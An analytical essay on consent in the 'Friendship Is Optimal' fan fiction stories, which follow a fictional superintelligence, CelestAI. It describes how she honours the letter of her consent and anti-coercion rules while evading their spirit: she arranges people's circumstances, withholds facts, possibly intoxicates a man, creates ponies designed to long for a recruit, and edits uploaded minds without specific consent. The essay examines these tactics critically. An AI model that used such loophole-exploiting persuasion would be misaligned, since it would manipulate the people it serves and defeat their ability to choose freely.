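# Consent, persuasion and uploading in Chatoyance's Optimalverse stories

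## The stories and the rule that humans must agree

"Friendship Is Optimal" is a science fiction story by a writer known as Iceman. It appeared in November 2012 on FimFiction, an archive of fan fiction about the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. It follows CelestAI, a superintelligence that starts out running an online game and ends up moving most of humanity into a virtual world of talking ponies. Iceman let other writers set stories in the same world, which fans call the Optimalverse. Chatoyance's "Friendship Is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens" is one of those stories.

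Both stories depend on the rule that CelestAI may upload people only if they agree. To upload someone, she records the brain in a process that destroys it, then runs the mind as a pony in Equestria, the land where the series takes place. The stories call this emigration, which suggests that people could come back, but they have no body to return to. It therefore matters a great deal what CelestAI has to do to get a yes, and the rule requires surprisingly little.

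### Iceman's premise

Hasbro, the toy company that owns My Little Pony, hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game, Equestria Online, for the series's unexpectedly large adult audience. The studio's head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. Her previous game, The Fall of Asgard, had an AI called Loki, which the studio shut down after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. For Equestria Online she builds CelestAI, who looks and talks like Princess Celestia, the ruler of Equestria in the series. Hanna gives her a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

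According to TV Tropes, a volunteer-written wiki about plot devices in fiction, Hanna takes the risk because she wants a well-made AI to exist before someone careless makes a bad one. Her worry proves partly justified, since CelestAI later destroys several rival systems, including one that was about to release a synthetic plague to force every human face into something like a smile. Iceman wanted to draw attention to AI safety. His announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss that subject, describes the story as being about an "optimizer", a system that looks for whatever action scores best against a fixed goal. Members of the forum helped edit the story.

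"Values" in CelestAI's goal means whatever a particular person cares about, and she doesn't judge it. Lars, a Hofvarpnir businessman, spends his life in Equestria drinking and having sex. David, a lonely student, has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he likes starting from nothing. Friendship and ponies are the only means Hanna allowed, and in a running joke, CelestAI corrects her own sentences to put the phrase back in.

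This goal doesn't mention uploading, but CelestAI works out for herself that uploading people serves it. She first meets people through the PonyPad, a cheap game device, where she can only talk to them and run the game. They put it down to go to work, and eventually they get ill and die. Once she has uploaded someone, she knows the mind completely and can measure its satisfaction against the highest value it could reach. She builds a shard around the person, a separate version of Equestria with inhabitants she designs for that person's benefit. She removes the biological functions nobody enjoys but keeps eating and sex, and her ponies don't age. She can satisfy an uploaded mind every hour for as long as the computers run, instead of a few hours a day for some decades. With no other limits, an AI with this goal would upload people whether or not they agreed.

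### What the rule asks for

Hanna gave CelestAI limits along with the goal. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI needs a person's consent to upload them and may not directly coerce anyone into it. She may alter how someone thinks or feels only if the person wants the change at a fundamental level and says so aloud or in writing. She has to obey the exact wording of these rules, but not their spirit.

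Without the limit on changing minds, the rule about uploading would be worthless, because CelestAI understands brains and could edit a refusal into an acceptance. Because of the limit, she has to work on people from the outside, through what they see and hear and what happens to them.

The rule still leaves CelestAI plenty of room, as Lars finds out. He has a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that she could have changed him to enjoy it, and that he would have refused if she had offered at the start. He asks why she didn't set things up so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him, and he realises that she used the bad month to do just that. He asks for the modification and gets it, which satisfies the letter of the rule.

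CelestAI seems to make some changes without a separate request. As part of the upload, CelestAI adjusts new ponies so that they can walk at once, know the right social gestures and find other ponies attractive. People who agree to emigrate are therefore apparently also agreeing to some changes to their minds, whether or not they have thought about that.

The rule also doesn't require speakers to understand what will follow or to be in a fit state to decide. Saying the right words is enough. Lars gets drunk on one virtual beer at an Equestria Experience, a centre where people visit Equestria in virtual reality and can ask to be uploaded. The story hints that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. If so, the limit on changing minds strangely doesn't cover intoxication. There also seems to be no minimum age. A young girl named Rachel runs away from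 an abusive mother to one of the centres and becomes a pegasus filly. No human clinic would accept a child's word alone for an operation that destroys her brain, though most readers will be glad for her, and it is hard to want a rule that would have sent her home.

CelestAI needs only a person's word to upload them, but uploaded people who ask to die also need her approval. She lets some of them die, provided she is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

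The rule's widest gap is in how it defines "coercion". CelestAI may not coerce people, but under the definition Hanna gave her, putting them in a situation where their "own choices" make them likelier to upload doesn't count. Lars objects that this amounts to the same thing. CelestAI answers that it isn't coercion as her programming defines it, and she is bound only by that definition. Lars has good reason to complain. He had been very critical of the uploading deal that CelestAI negotiated with Hasbro, and went along with it only for the money and because he could take the credit for the idea. Then people emigrated, including those who did essential and unpleasant jobs, and there was less and less for him to buy. CelestAI never had to threaten him, because her offer stayed open while life outside got worse with each person who accepted it.

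### The honesty rule

CelestAI is also limited in what she can say. By her own account, she can tell Hofvarpnir employees only "things that I believe to be true". This would give some protection to a person who asked direct, well-chosen questions, but it governs only her statements. She can still leave facts out, choose which true thing to mention first, and pick whatever image will stay with the listener. Lars becomes a pony even though the rule applies to him throughout.

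The rule about honesty, as CelestAI words it, covers Hofvarpnir employees but apparently not the public. TV Tropes mentions no equivalent for other people, only "occasions" when she has to tell the truth, which suggests that on other occasions she doesn't. To get David to emigrate, CelestAI plays on his failures in dating. She tells him that the most attractive 70% of women at college chase the top 30% of men, the bad boys, and that everyone has lied to him about girls wanting someone nice. The story doesn't establish whether any of this is true. It persuades David, who already has a pony girlfriend in the game, and Hanna's limits require only that he be persuaded.

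CelestAI does not necessarily lie to players all the time. She has good reason to avoid lying, since people who catch her will be harder to persuade and uploads who feel cheated will be less satisfied. But these reasons hold only as long as honesty is the easier way to get what she wants.

### Why the effort goes into getting a yes

People often talk about a rule like Hanna's as though it taught the AI to respect consent. It does something much narrower. An optimizer has a goal, which tells it what to want, and it may have constraints, which strike certain actions off the list. Hanna put consent on the second side. In symbols, which are not Iceman's, CelestAI facing one person chooses an approach $m$ so as to

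$$\text{maximise } \; p(m)\,S - c(m), \quad \text{and never uploads without a yes.}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the chance that the approach produces a yes, $S$ is the satisfaction she expects to supply after the upload, and $c(m)$ is the approach's downside for her, including any unhappiness it causes along the way. An approach might be a frank conversation, a flattering one, or a year of small changes to somebody's circumstances.

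The way a person came to say yes enters that expression only as a cost. If someone cares a great deal about making up their own mind, CelestAI counts that, because her job is to satisfy their values. But $S$ covers a life with no natural end, so a few months of being steered, even if the person resents it, matter very little by comparison. She therefore chooses almost entirely by $p(m)$, taking the approach most likely to work. She uses cost to choose between approaches that would work about equally well, so if a plain explanation is enough, she gives one.

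A doctor or recruiter who took consent seriously would accept a refusal as settling the question, at least for a while, but CelestAI treats it as a fact about a person's present state that she can work to change. Because the rule stops her from taking people by force, she uses her intelligence to persuade them instead. Contributors to TV Tropes point out that once she has enough influence over the outside world, she can arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first.

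The rule still gives people some protection. CelestAI never breaks it, and in Iceman's story one man holds out until he dies. A defender of Hanna could add that she was in a hurry, with worse machines on the way, and that a crude rule she could state precisely was better than a subtler one she couldn't. That is a fair defense of Hanna, but it doesn't help the person talking to CelestAI, who faces a mind far beyond their own and has only the right not to say yes.

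### Chatoyance and "Caelum Est Conterrens"

Jennifer Diane Reitz published on FimFiction as Chatoyance, according to her own site. She already had a following there for her stories in The Conversion Bureau, another shared setting in which humans become ponies. Her branch of that setting is large enough to have its own name on TV Tropes, the "Chatoverse". "Caelum Est Conterrens" is her best-documented contribution to the Optimalverse. It probably began in December 2012, a few weeks after Iceman's story, since one of the first commenters was pleased to have something to read over winter break. The Latin title means roughly "Heaven is terrifying". A commenter quickly corrected a grammatical mistake in her first version of it.

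Chatoyance describes the story's protagonist, Síofra, as a middle-aged woman "enamored" of Equestria Online who has to face what permanent emigration means and whether she can trust the AI offering it. Iceman had already written about a player's decision through David, but his story is divided among several characters and goes on to cover the rest of the universe. Chatoyance stays with one person and spends more time on the decision. An early reader thought this filled a gap in the original, which had never quite shown how normal players become involved enough to consider emigrating. The honesty rule doesn't cover Síofra because she doesn't work for Hofvarpnir, so she lacks even the limited guarantee Lars has that CelestAI is telling the truth.

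In the opening chapters, the PonyPad is a consumer product, and Chatoyance includes part of its user manual, which promises no in-app purchases. One reader complained that this didn't fit the original, where Hasbro wanted a $50 device and a monthly subscription. The PonyPad also has a pause button, which is unusual for an online game that thousands of people play at once. Chatoyance explained in the comments that it freezes only the player's own character, whom nothing in the game can then touch. Another reader replied that their own PonyPad probably wouldn't have one, because they liked the danger. That reply fits the setting well, since there is no reason for any two people to get the same machine if CelestAI satisfies each person's values.

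The same goes for how CelestAI talks. A reader worried that Chatoyance might change CelestAI's personality to suit the plot. The person who replied is apparently Iceman, since they accept criticism of "Friendship Is Optimal" as their own. They granted that Chatoyance's Celestia might speak in a voice they wouldn't have used, but argued that this is fine because she would be tailoring herself to Síofra. They also called it a fair criticism of the original that CelestAI sounds the same with every character, "when of course she would" talk to each of them differently. She must still follow her programming to its logical conclusion.

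That comment affects how to read everything CelestAI says in "Caelum". She tailors her account of uploading, and of what will become of Síofra afterwards, to Síofra. A player with different fears would hear a different account, and the two players would learn little from comparing them except that they differed. Some readers sensed this from the first chapter, where the game greets Síofra aloud and pronounces her Irish name perfectly with no sign of how it knew. One reader found that a little disturbing, while another asked whether that wasn't how games were supposed to work.

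## How Síofra comes to say yes, and what is done to her

Síofra Aisling, whose name the game pronounces so well, is 46. She lives in Berlin, hates her job and can't stand her colleagues. In the opening chapters her counters are full of ramen and her work is poor. One reader couldn't tell whether the game had caused this or she had lived that way before she got her PonyPad.

It matters whether Síofra was unhappy before she started playing. If she was, CelestAI offered her something better. If the game made her unhappy, CelestAI later offered to replace a life she had helped to spoil. Both could easily be partly true, since someone with a bad job has good reason to stay up playing, and staying up makes her worse at the job. The consent rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

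### From the PonyPad to the chair

At first Síofra risks very little. She can switch the PonyPad off whenever she likes and lose nothing except an evening's entertainment.

Early on, CelestAI gives Síofra the good advice to go to bed, which one reader called "Priceless". An ordinary game company would like her to keep playing, but CelestAI wants to satisfy her values, and exhausted people are seldom satisfied. The advice also helps CelestAI persuade Síofra later, since someone who gets kind and sensible advice about small things will be readier to take advice about a big one. Another reader's comment on the early chapters, "So manipulative and not", is about right, because given CelestAI's goal, looking after Síofra and bringing her closer to uploading are the same project.

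By the time Síofra emigrates, she also has friends in Equestria, where she is called Lavender Rhapsody and has a bedroom in the castle at Canterlot, the capital. A castle maid called Limeade is a dear friend, and a stallion called Thunder Steed is plainly smitten with her. CelestAI almost certainly made them both. *Caelum Est Conterrens* describes the most common kind of shard as a mixture of uploaded humans and ponies whom CelestAI created to satisfy them. The created ponies have minds equal in every respect to human ones, and CelestAI satisfies their values in return.

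Thunder Steed is much more persuasive than a puppet would be, because he really does want Síofra to come. When she wakes up in Equestria, he tells her how grateful he is to finally have her there and that his world is complete, which implies that it wasn't until she agreed. Before then she can still refuse, but refusing means keeping him waiting. Knowing that CelestAI designed him wouldn't help her much, because he would miss her just the same.

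Síofra also gets to see Equestria in virtual reality. On waking, she finds that the version of Celestia at the Equestria Experience didn't do the real one justice. Síofra can't learn from a visit whether the pony who wakes up after the upload will be her, which is the question that worries her most. She can find out whether she likes Equestria, and go home if she doesn't, but however many visits she makes, she experiences it only as someone who still has a brain to return to.

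After the upload, Síofra decides that she isn't a copy, a "P-Zombie" or a Chinese Room, so these are presumably what she had feared. A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. The Chinese Room is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so produces sensible replies in a language he doesn't understand. In both cases, the outward behaviour is perfect but experience or understanding is missing. CelestAI couldn't rule that out with a demonstration, because she can only show Síofra uploaded people behaving normally.

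Celestia later says that Síofra struggled with the decision. Síofra could have kept refusing for as long as she liked, but she would have had to stay in Berlin with the job and without Thunder Steed.

### Ten hours in the machine

Chapter 10, "Her First Breath", begins with the disposal of Síofra's body after the recording is over. A thin layer of ash covers the top of her head, where the machinery has burned off the hair and skin to make a sterile surface. A thick silvery umbilical runs into a hole in her skull and connects her to CelestAI.

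The machinery has sent billions of tiny tubes through this hole. Each tube has a ring of wires at its tip, narrower than a blood cell, that branch like trees. The wires grow along the branches of her nerve cells until they reach a synapse, the junction where one cell passes signals to another. They record what they find there, and the tubes draw away the debris. After ten hours, an intricate metal structure has replaced the brain in her skull, with tendrils running down where her spinal cord presumably was.

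The umbilical then detaches and the body, now an "empty", goes into a cooling chamber. CelestAI chills it to below 70 kelvins, about −203 °C, which makes it brittle enough to shatter into fine powder. She sifts out the metal for reuse and bags the rest as compost. Celestial Gardeners, a firm with an excellent reputation, sells the compost, and people who haven't emigrated apparently use it in their gardens.

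Turning Síofra's body into compost is gruesome, but it's hard to say whom it harms. If she survives as a pony, she no longer needs the body, and an optimizer would naturally find a use for it. If she doesn't survive, her death is a far greater harm than the composting.

Whether she survives depends partly on the kind of procedure. The Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, distinguishes two ways of uploading a person. In one, technicians cut the brain into extremely thin slices after death, image them with an electron microscope and build an electronic replica. In the other, electronic parts replace the neurons one by one until the whole brain is synthetic, without the original consciousness ever stopping. Many people who would accept the gradual method think scanning kills the original and produces somebody else with the same memories.

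Síofra's upload begins like gradual replacement. The wires take over from her brain piece by piece, inside her skull, and Chatoyance says they mimic both the form and function of living cells. If the wires carry on the brain's activity throughout, there is a decent case that Síofra is still there at the end of the ten hours. But CelestAI then takes the recorded pattern, edits it, and starts it running somewhere else. Someone who trusts gradual replacement because it never interrupts anything has no reason to trust that last step.

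One could reply that preferring slow methods doesn't make sense. If a slow procedure and a fast one end with exactly the same structure, it is odd that the slow one should save a person's life and the fast one end it. People who find this convincing usually think that a person is a pattern that can survive a move to different hardware. They needn't worry about the umbilical or the compost, but they should worry about the editing, because CelestAI changes the pattern.

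### What CelestAI keeps

In fact she throws most of it away to save memory, on the grounds that the discarded part, "the ancient and universal operating system of the primate brain", is the same in every human. She replaces it with a shared base called Human.OS and runs what remains of Síofra on top of that.

The base CelestAI puts in isn't identical to what she took out, because she has corrected "countless flaws and errors and extravagances and evolutionary dead ends". If it were identical, the replacement could be harmless. When a thousand computers hold identical copies of a file, their owner can delete all but one and let every machine read from it without losing any information. The saving would be worthwhile, since CelestAI runs an enormous number of minds. (Chatoyance puts the total at more than a hundred billion and, one paragraph later, at more than a hundred million, so one figure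 is presumably a slip.)

Chatoyance doesn't list the flaws, and CelestAI decided what counted as one while Síofra wasn't awake. Some of them may be uncontroversial, but others may not be. For example, a tendency to grow suspicious when a powerful stranger is extremely kind might well be common to all humans, and CelestAI might well see it as an error. Nothing in the chapter shows that she removed anything like that.

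CelestAI also repairs damage particular to Síofra, who has had tiny strokes and knocks to the head. As a child she crashed her bicycle down a flight of stairs, hit her head on the lowest step and lost half her sense of smell. When she wakes up, all of this damage is gone, along with smaller disabilities she had learned to ignore because she had no hope of a cure. It's hard to imagine her refusing these repairs. But the wires can only record tissue that exists, so to replace what she lost decades ago, CelestAI has to work out what would probably have been there. A good guess is presumably as good as the original for a sense of smell, but anything closer to her character would be partly CelestAI's invention.

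The word "repair" also covers more than injuries. Síofra's first meals in Equestria are overwhelming, and Celestia explains that food tasted much like this to Síofra when she was a young child. According to Celestia, humans lose more than half their taste buds by maturity and nearly as much of their sense of smell, and she restores both to everyone who emigrates. Síofra finds this slightly disconcerting. CelestAI's standard for a healthy mind is therefore a condition that, by her own account, no adult human has ever been in, rather than that of an uninjured woman of 46. By that standard, much else about adults could count as damage.

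### Comfort and attraction

Síofra notices almost at once that her hooves feel as if she had always had them. Before she can ask why, Celestia tells her that she "would not value having to learn to walk" like a newborn, or feeling alien in her new body, so Celestia dealt with this before waking her. Lars had to get through a miserable first month, but Síofra is made comfortable without having to ask, presumably because a delay would have achieved nothing in her case.

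Celestia's explanation is kind and almost certainly correct, but it is based on what Síofra would value and mentions nothing she agreed to. Her one request to emigrate apparently had to count as consent to the shared base and the repairs as well as the new instincts.

Celestia leaves out another change. When Thunder Steed first embraces Síofra, his scent makes her heart beat faster, "though she knew not why", and she lays her neck across his back by instinct, as a horse would. By the end of the day he has kissed her. Celestia's account covers walking, galloping and handling objects, but not attraction to stallions. Síofra was probably already fond of him from the game, and that fondness is her own, but the racing heart almost certainly comes from CelestAI, as it does for new ponies in Iceman's story.

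She might well have chosen this change too, since she moved to another world partly for a stallion and wouldn't have wanted to find him physically repellent. But she doesn't know there was anything to choose. Throughout her first day she learns about changes by noticing them and getting curious, and she can't get curious about this one because it feels like falling in love.

### The minutes she can't remember

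At bedtime Síofra tells Celestia what is bothering her. The last thing she clearly remembers is walking past the plastic Pinkie Pie statue outside the Equestria Experience. She very faintly remembers the chair and something about having no money. She wants to know what she was thinking at the end, and whether she was scared or brave.

Celestia says she doesn't know, because she wasn't yet connected to Síofra's mind. People seldom remember the last few minutes before emigration, since the memories have no time to consolidate, and Síofra remembers more than most. This makes sense because the machine's wires record synapses, and the brain needs time to turn a recent experience into lasting changes in them.

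Síofra then asks whether she said anything. Celestia answers, "No, you did not," and adds that Síofra was very quiet. She says Síofra sat for a bit, lay back and took some deep breaths, with a raised heart rate. Celestia then says that Síofra stated her wish to emigrate "in a clear and firm voice".

Taken literally, Celestia's answers contradict each other on the one point that matters under the consent rule. They are consistent if she meant that Síofra said nothing apart from the request. Síofra had just been asking about her thoughts and fears, so "Did I say anything?" could easily mean "Did I say anything about how I felt?" A more suspicious reading is that the first answer was true, and Celestia changed it when she realised what she had admitted.

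The innocent reading is much more likely. A superintelligence that wanted to invent a yes would be very unlikely to begin by denying that there was one. CelestAI is also built to require consent, so she could not have uploaded Síofra without a yes. But Síofra can't check any of this, because everything she knows about her own consent comes from Celestia, who has no obligation to tell her the truth.

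CelestAI could perhaps have done more to reassure Síofra. She knows Síofra's heart rate, how she breathed, and that she didn't clutch the arms of the chair as some people do. She could presumably play the scene back, but she doesn't offer to and Síofra doesn't ask. CelestAI can also restore the sense of smell Síofra lost in childhood, yet she leaves a gap in her memory where the most important decision of her life should be. Leaving the gap is more honest, because a manufactured memory of saying yes would be a forgery.

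If people seldom keep those minutes, hardly any of the humans who live in Equestria remember agreeing to come.

Síofra doesn't pursue the matter, because Celestia has turned the conversation to courage. Celestia tells her twice that she was very brave, and Síofra, who has never thought of herself that way, starts to wonder whether it could be true. She decides she will need time and more evidence before she believes it, but she doesn't ask for any evidence that she said yes.

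### Whether she is still herself

Síofra next asks whether she is still herself. Celestia laughs and asks for her name, and she says Lavender Rhapsody. Celestia asks what it was before. Síofra gives her old name, her age and her opinion of her job, and insists that she remembers her whole life apart from the last few moments. When Celestia sounds doubtful, Síofra gets annoyed and suspects that Celestia is making fun of her. Celestia then points out that Síofra has answered her own question.

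Síofra accepts this. As far as she can tell from her memories and feelings, she is the woman who walked through Berlin that day. But a copy would have the same memories and be just as sure, and a philosophical zombie would give the same answers without feeling anything. The test could therefore only have detected a badly botched upload.

In Celestia's defence, nobody has a better test. People who wake up from an operation also rely on their memories and on feeling like themselves, and we don't usually tell them that they may be someone else. But surgeons don't edit a patient's sense of what feels normal while she is asleep, as CelestAI did with Síofra's sense of her body. Nobody in the chapter tells Síofra that most of her recorded mind was discarded, either. If she knew, she might still conclude that she was the same person, but the question would be harder to answer.

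Some evidence suggests that CelestAI hasn't changed her very much. Síofra says she has been checking herself all day against her old life. She can still doubt and take offence, even at Celestia. If CelestAI had wanted a pony who never raised the subject, she could presumably have made one.

Some emigrants go much further than Síofra. Earlier in the day she learns that ponies can have foals and worries that hers might turn out to be other human minds. Celestia assures her that her children will be entirely new beings, but adds that some emigrants have chosen to be born again in Equestria because an unhappy childhood ruined their lives. "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide," she says. By her account these people choose to do this, so a change on this scale apparently requires the person's own decision. Celestia says that they do it in all sorts of ways. She doesn't say how much they remember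 afterwards, but anyone who chose to start again with no memories would fail the test that Síofra has just passed.

Once she is satisfied that she is herself, Síofra feels deeply ashamed of having made such a fuss. Celestia, who hears the thought, tells her to be proud of herself for deciding. Síofra finds it odd that she doesn't mind having her thoughts read. She reflects that Celestia can only do good things, then accurately corrects this to "Or at least satisfying things," and the correction doesn't trouble her.

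Síofra finds it curious that Celestia still asks her questions out loud. Celestia had to ask before the upload, but now she knows what Síofra feels before Síofra does. Síofra wonders whether being asked somehow satisfies values, and it probably does. Celestia asks permission for only one thing she does to Síofra that day, when she offers to stay for a while and sing her a lullaby. Part of Síofra is embarrassed and rebels, but she finds herself nodding because it is what her heart wants.

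## Whether a yes won by a superhuman persuader is valid

Under Hanna's rule, Síofra's request to emigrate is enough to count as consent. TV Tropes describes what CelestAI does to people in Iceman's story as "completely consensual", and under that rule it is. Medical ethicists require more, because saying yes is a way of giving permission that can fail, for example when the patient is delirious or the surgeon has lied.

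### What a hospital would ask

The standard conditions for valid consent owe a lot to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) and Ruth Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Patients must be competent to decide and must understand what they are agreeing to, and nobody else may control the decision. Their consent covers only what they authorised, and where possible they can take it back.

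Síofra was almost certainly competent. She is an adult who holds down a job, though not very well, and there is no sign that CelestAI got her drunk, as she may have done to Lars. Her heart was racing, but most people's hearts race before surgery. If Celestia's account is accurate, Síofra also spoke deliberately, which is more than the rule requires. According to TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts about the story, CelestAI would accept a yes blurted out in anger or frustration, whereas a surgeon would be struck off for operating on that basis.

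It's less clear how much Síofra understood. Someone had told her that Celestia constantly monitors every pony's thoughts, though Chatoyance doesn't make clear whether this was before the upload or on her first day as a pony. When she wakes up she asks, "Did I make it?", so she apparently knew she might not. But she is surprised to learn that ponies have children, and that the standard repairs have changed how food tastes. These facts are simple enough to fit on one page, and the PonyPad already came with a manual where CelestAI could have put them.

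The scope of her yes is a bigger problem. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, her surgeon found that the left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the operation was unlawful without her consent, even though he had done it skilfully. CelestAI also found things to fix while Síofra was unconscious. She could argue that Síofra's request to emigrate covered some of the changes, since a pony needs to be able to control her legs. That argument is much harder to make for Síofra's new response to the scent of a stallion.

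Síofra can't take her consent back, because she sleeps through all ten hours and at some point too little of her brain is left to return to. That alone doesn't make her consent invalid, since people validly agree to amputations and to donating a kidney. But doctors are usually stricter about consent when a procedure is permanent, with second opinions and waiting periods, while Hanna's rule requires no more for destroying a brain than for a small change of mood.

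According to TV Tropes, people in some Optimalverse stories stay conscious while the machinery uploads their neurons one at a time, but form no memories during the process. If so, someone could change their mind halfway through, beg the machine to stop, and wake up in Equestria without remembering any of it.

That leaves the question of control. Faden and Beauchamp divide influences into three kinds. Coercion always defeats consent, persuasion by reasons never does, and manipulation does when it is strong enough. CelestAI didn't threaten Síofra, so her yes was voluntary unless CelestAI manipulated her.

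### An argument about Lars

Two readers on LessWrong argued about whether CelestAI manipulates people, using Lars as their example. One thought that Lars's life of drink and sex was beneath him and that a better AI would have led him to want more. The other defended Lars, arguing that if a person is content with his life, and content to be content with it, nobody has any right to improve him.

Lars's critic pointed out that CelestAI changes what people want all the time through what she leaves out, how she tells the rest, and what she arranges to happen to them. Lars's defender didn't accept that this was the same as changing their values, and thought that CelestAI gave people selected information and they changed their plans.

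The defender then distinguished between two ways of changing a mind. It is acceptable, in the defender's view, to try to talk someone into murder by telling them facts they don't know, showing that their other preferences conflict with their objection to it, or offering a new moral argument. It is not acceptable to hum a tune designed to overwrite the objection in their brain. The defender compared the tune to a buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more data than it has room for, so that the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. An argument appeals to the listener's reasons, so the person they become follows from the person they were, whereas the tune exploits a fault and leaves somebody else in their place. The defender admitted that this moral distinction isn't found in nature and exists because people care about it, but held that a persuader can't make the tune acceptable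 by first making people stop caring.

Lars's critic replied with word ladders, puzzles that turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time: COLD, CORD, CARD, WARD, WARM. Every step is a real word, and the last word means the opposite of the first. Human values are never fully consistent, and a strong enough persuader can use each inconsistency to move someone one small, permitted step. CelestAI would therefore rarely need the tune. If people banned it, she would reach the same result another way, and the critic saw no rational reason to prefer one route to the other.

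That last point is wrong, because the validity of consent depends on how it was obtained. Two patients may have the same operation, but it matters a great deal if one signed the form after a frank conversation and the other signed it while drugged.

But the ladder seriously weakens the idea that a series of permitted steps is always all right. A player can also get from COLD to BOLT, just as legally. Suppose CelestAI could have used honest reasons to lead Síofra either to Equestria or to a contented old age in Berlin. Both outcomes would pass the defender's test, because each future Síofra would follow from the present one. She would have taken every step herself, even though CelestAI had chosen where they led.

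CelestAI probably couldn't talk everyone into everything. Even Lars's critic allowed that Gandhi might have built up too much resistance for anyone to talk him into murder. Síofra needed much less persuading, since she hated her job and loved Equestria before anyone asked her to emigrate.

A yes also normally tells us something about whether the choice was a good one. How much it tells us depends on the ratio

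$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the choice is good for her})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the choice is bad for her})}.$$

Suppose an honest friend could talk Síofra into a good move 80% of the time and into a bad one 20% of the time. Because she is four times as likely to agree to a good move as a bad one, her yes multiplies the odds that the move is good by four. If a persuader succeeds 99% of the time either way, her yes leaves those odds unchanged.

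CelestAI isn't quite that bad, because she has no reason to talk Síofra into an unsatisfying life. But she can satisfy a copy's values just as well as Síofra's, so if uploading killed Síofra and left a happy copy behind, CelestAI would have had the same reason to seek the yes and about the same chance of getting it. Síofra's yes is therefore almost no evidence about whether she would survive uploading, which was the question that worried her most.

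### Whether anyone could write a better rule

The critic also claimed that humans can't define "hacking" precisely enough to stop an intelligence far above their own. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* gives some support to this. It describes an AI that designs a future to impress the human who inspects it, and hides the suffering at a level of complexity no human mind could reach. The inspector judges the future by their values, but also by their habits of looking, such as how they follow up a first impression, and the AI can design for those habits too. A list of forbidden persuasion techniques would have the same weakness, because CelestAI would search for the most effective technique that wasn't on it.

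One could instead limit how far a person's values may drift over several years, however small the steps. Lars's critic considered a similar limit and thought it would push people towards never changing. That seems right, since plenty of people change enormously between 20 and 30 without anyone manipulating them.

The defender's distinction is still meaningful. Nobody has written a complete definition of fraud either, and swindlers keep finding ways around the existing ones, but honest trade is still different from fraud. The critic showed that people couldn't enforce the distinction against CelestAI by writing it down. They would need her to care about it, and Hanna didn't build her that way.

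Neither reader said much about the method CelestAI probably used most on Síofra, which was to make things true. Thunder Steed, for example, really longed for her, so there was no trick to see through. She also wasn't wary when she met him. As one of Chatoyance's first readers remarked, people who start a new game willingly accept whatever happens in it because they want to be entertained.

On some accounts this isn't manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argued roughly that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that they themselves consider faulty. CelestAI presumably thinks Síofra's feelings for Thunder Steed are appropriate. But it's hard to believe that CelestAI did nothing questionable when she supplied both the offer and the best reason to accept it.

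Real systems are much weaker persuaders than CelestAI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had started out disagreeing. Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, while tailoring it to the individual added less than a point. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive setup were inaccurate. These are large effects for conversations of around ten minutes, and models have improved a lot since then. But moving someone 16 points on a policy question is much less than persuading nearly anyone to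 give up their body. CelestAI also has months to persuade people and can change their lives as well as talk to them, neither of which the experiment tested.

### The case for a real yes

If everything CelestAI told Síofra was true, Síofra had an adviser who knew her extremely well, wanted her to be satisfied and never got impatient. Some of the advice people pay for is much worse. A salesman earns his commission whether or not the customer likes the car, but CelestAI gains nothing from uploading someone who ends up miserable.

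CelestAI may also have known for months what Síofra would say, but her answer could be predictable without being coerced. People who propose marriage often predict the answer and choose the setting, and that doesn't invalidate the acceptance. If CelestAI had kept quiet, Síofra's decision still wouldn't have been free of influence. Her employer and her habits would have kept her in Berlin, and neither was aimed at satisfying her values.

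Manipulation often stops working when the target finds out about it, but CelestAI's methods don't seem to. Lars worked out that she had used his bad month to make him want the modification, and he asked for it anyway. Síofra might well have said yes to Thunder Steed even if CelestAI had told her why he existed. This suggests that they were acting on reasons they accepted, though it may only mean that a good enough persuader doesn't need to hide its methods.

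This is a strong case that Síofra wanted to go. If a human friend had helped her reach the same decision in the same way, few people would call it invalid. But the case depends on the adviser being truthful, and Síofra has no guarantee of that. It also doesn't show that she consented to the changes nobody mentioned to her.

### Being glad afterwards

By bedtime on her first day as a pony, Síofra regrets only that she hesitated, though Chatoyance's cover picture had led one early reader to wonder what would make her regret her decision.

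People often treat this kind of gratitude as a justification. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (1972) defended parents' restrictions on children partly on the grounds that the children will later welcome them. A child who hated the dentist may thank her parents at 30, and we take her thanks seriously because the dentist treated her teeth without altering her judgment.

CelestAI edited the part of Síofra's mind that produces her gratitude. If the editing would have left her grateful whether or not emigration was good for her, then by the ratio described earlier, her gratitude is not evidence either way. TV Tropes contributors suspect that CelestAI alters all uploaded minds so that they never look too closely at whether they are copies. They also point out that Hanna, who ends the story as Princess Luna, badly wants not to have made a terrible mistake, and that CelestAI can satisfy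 that value like any other. CelestAI could do so by having made a good world or by keeping Hanna comfortable, and Hanna might not be able to tell which.

CelestAI designs the ponies she creates to be happy with their lives, so their approval may mean little. According to TV Tropes, Iceman himself has pointed out that for an uploaded rapist or killer, she might design victims who enjoy what happens to them. Their enjoyment would not count as permission for what was done to them.

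Síofra is in a much better position than they are, because she had a mind of her own for 46 years before CelestAI edited it. There is also some evidence that CelestAI doesn't simply manufacture approval. Lars was miserable for a month after his upload, and CelestAI could not change that until he asked. Síofra's health is better and she has friends who love her, so she would probably be glad even if CelestAI had not edited her mind.

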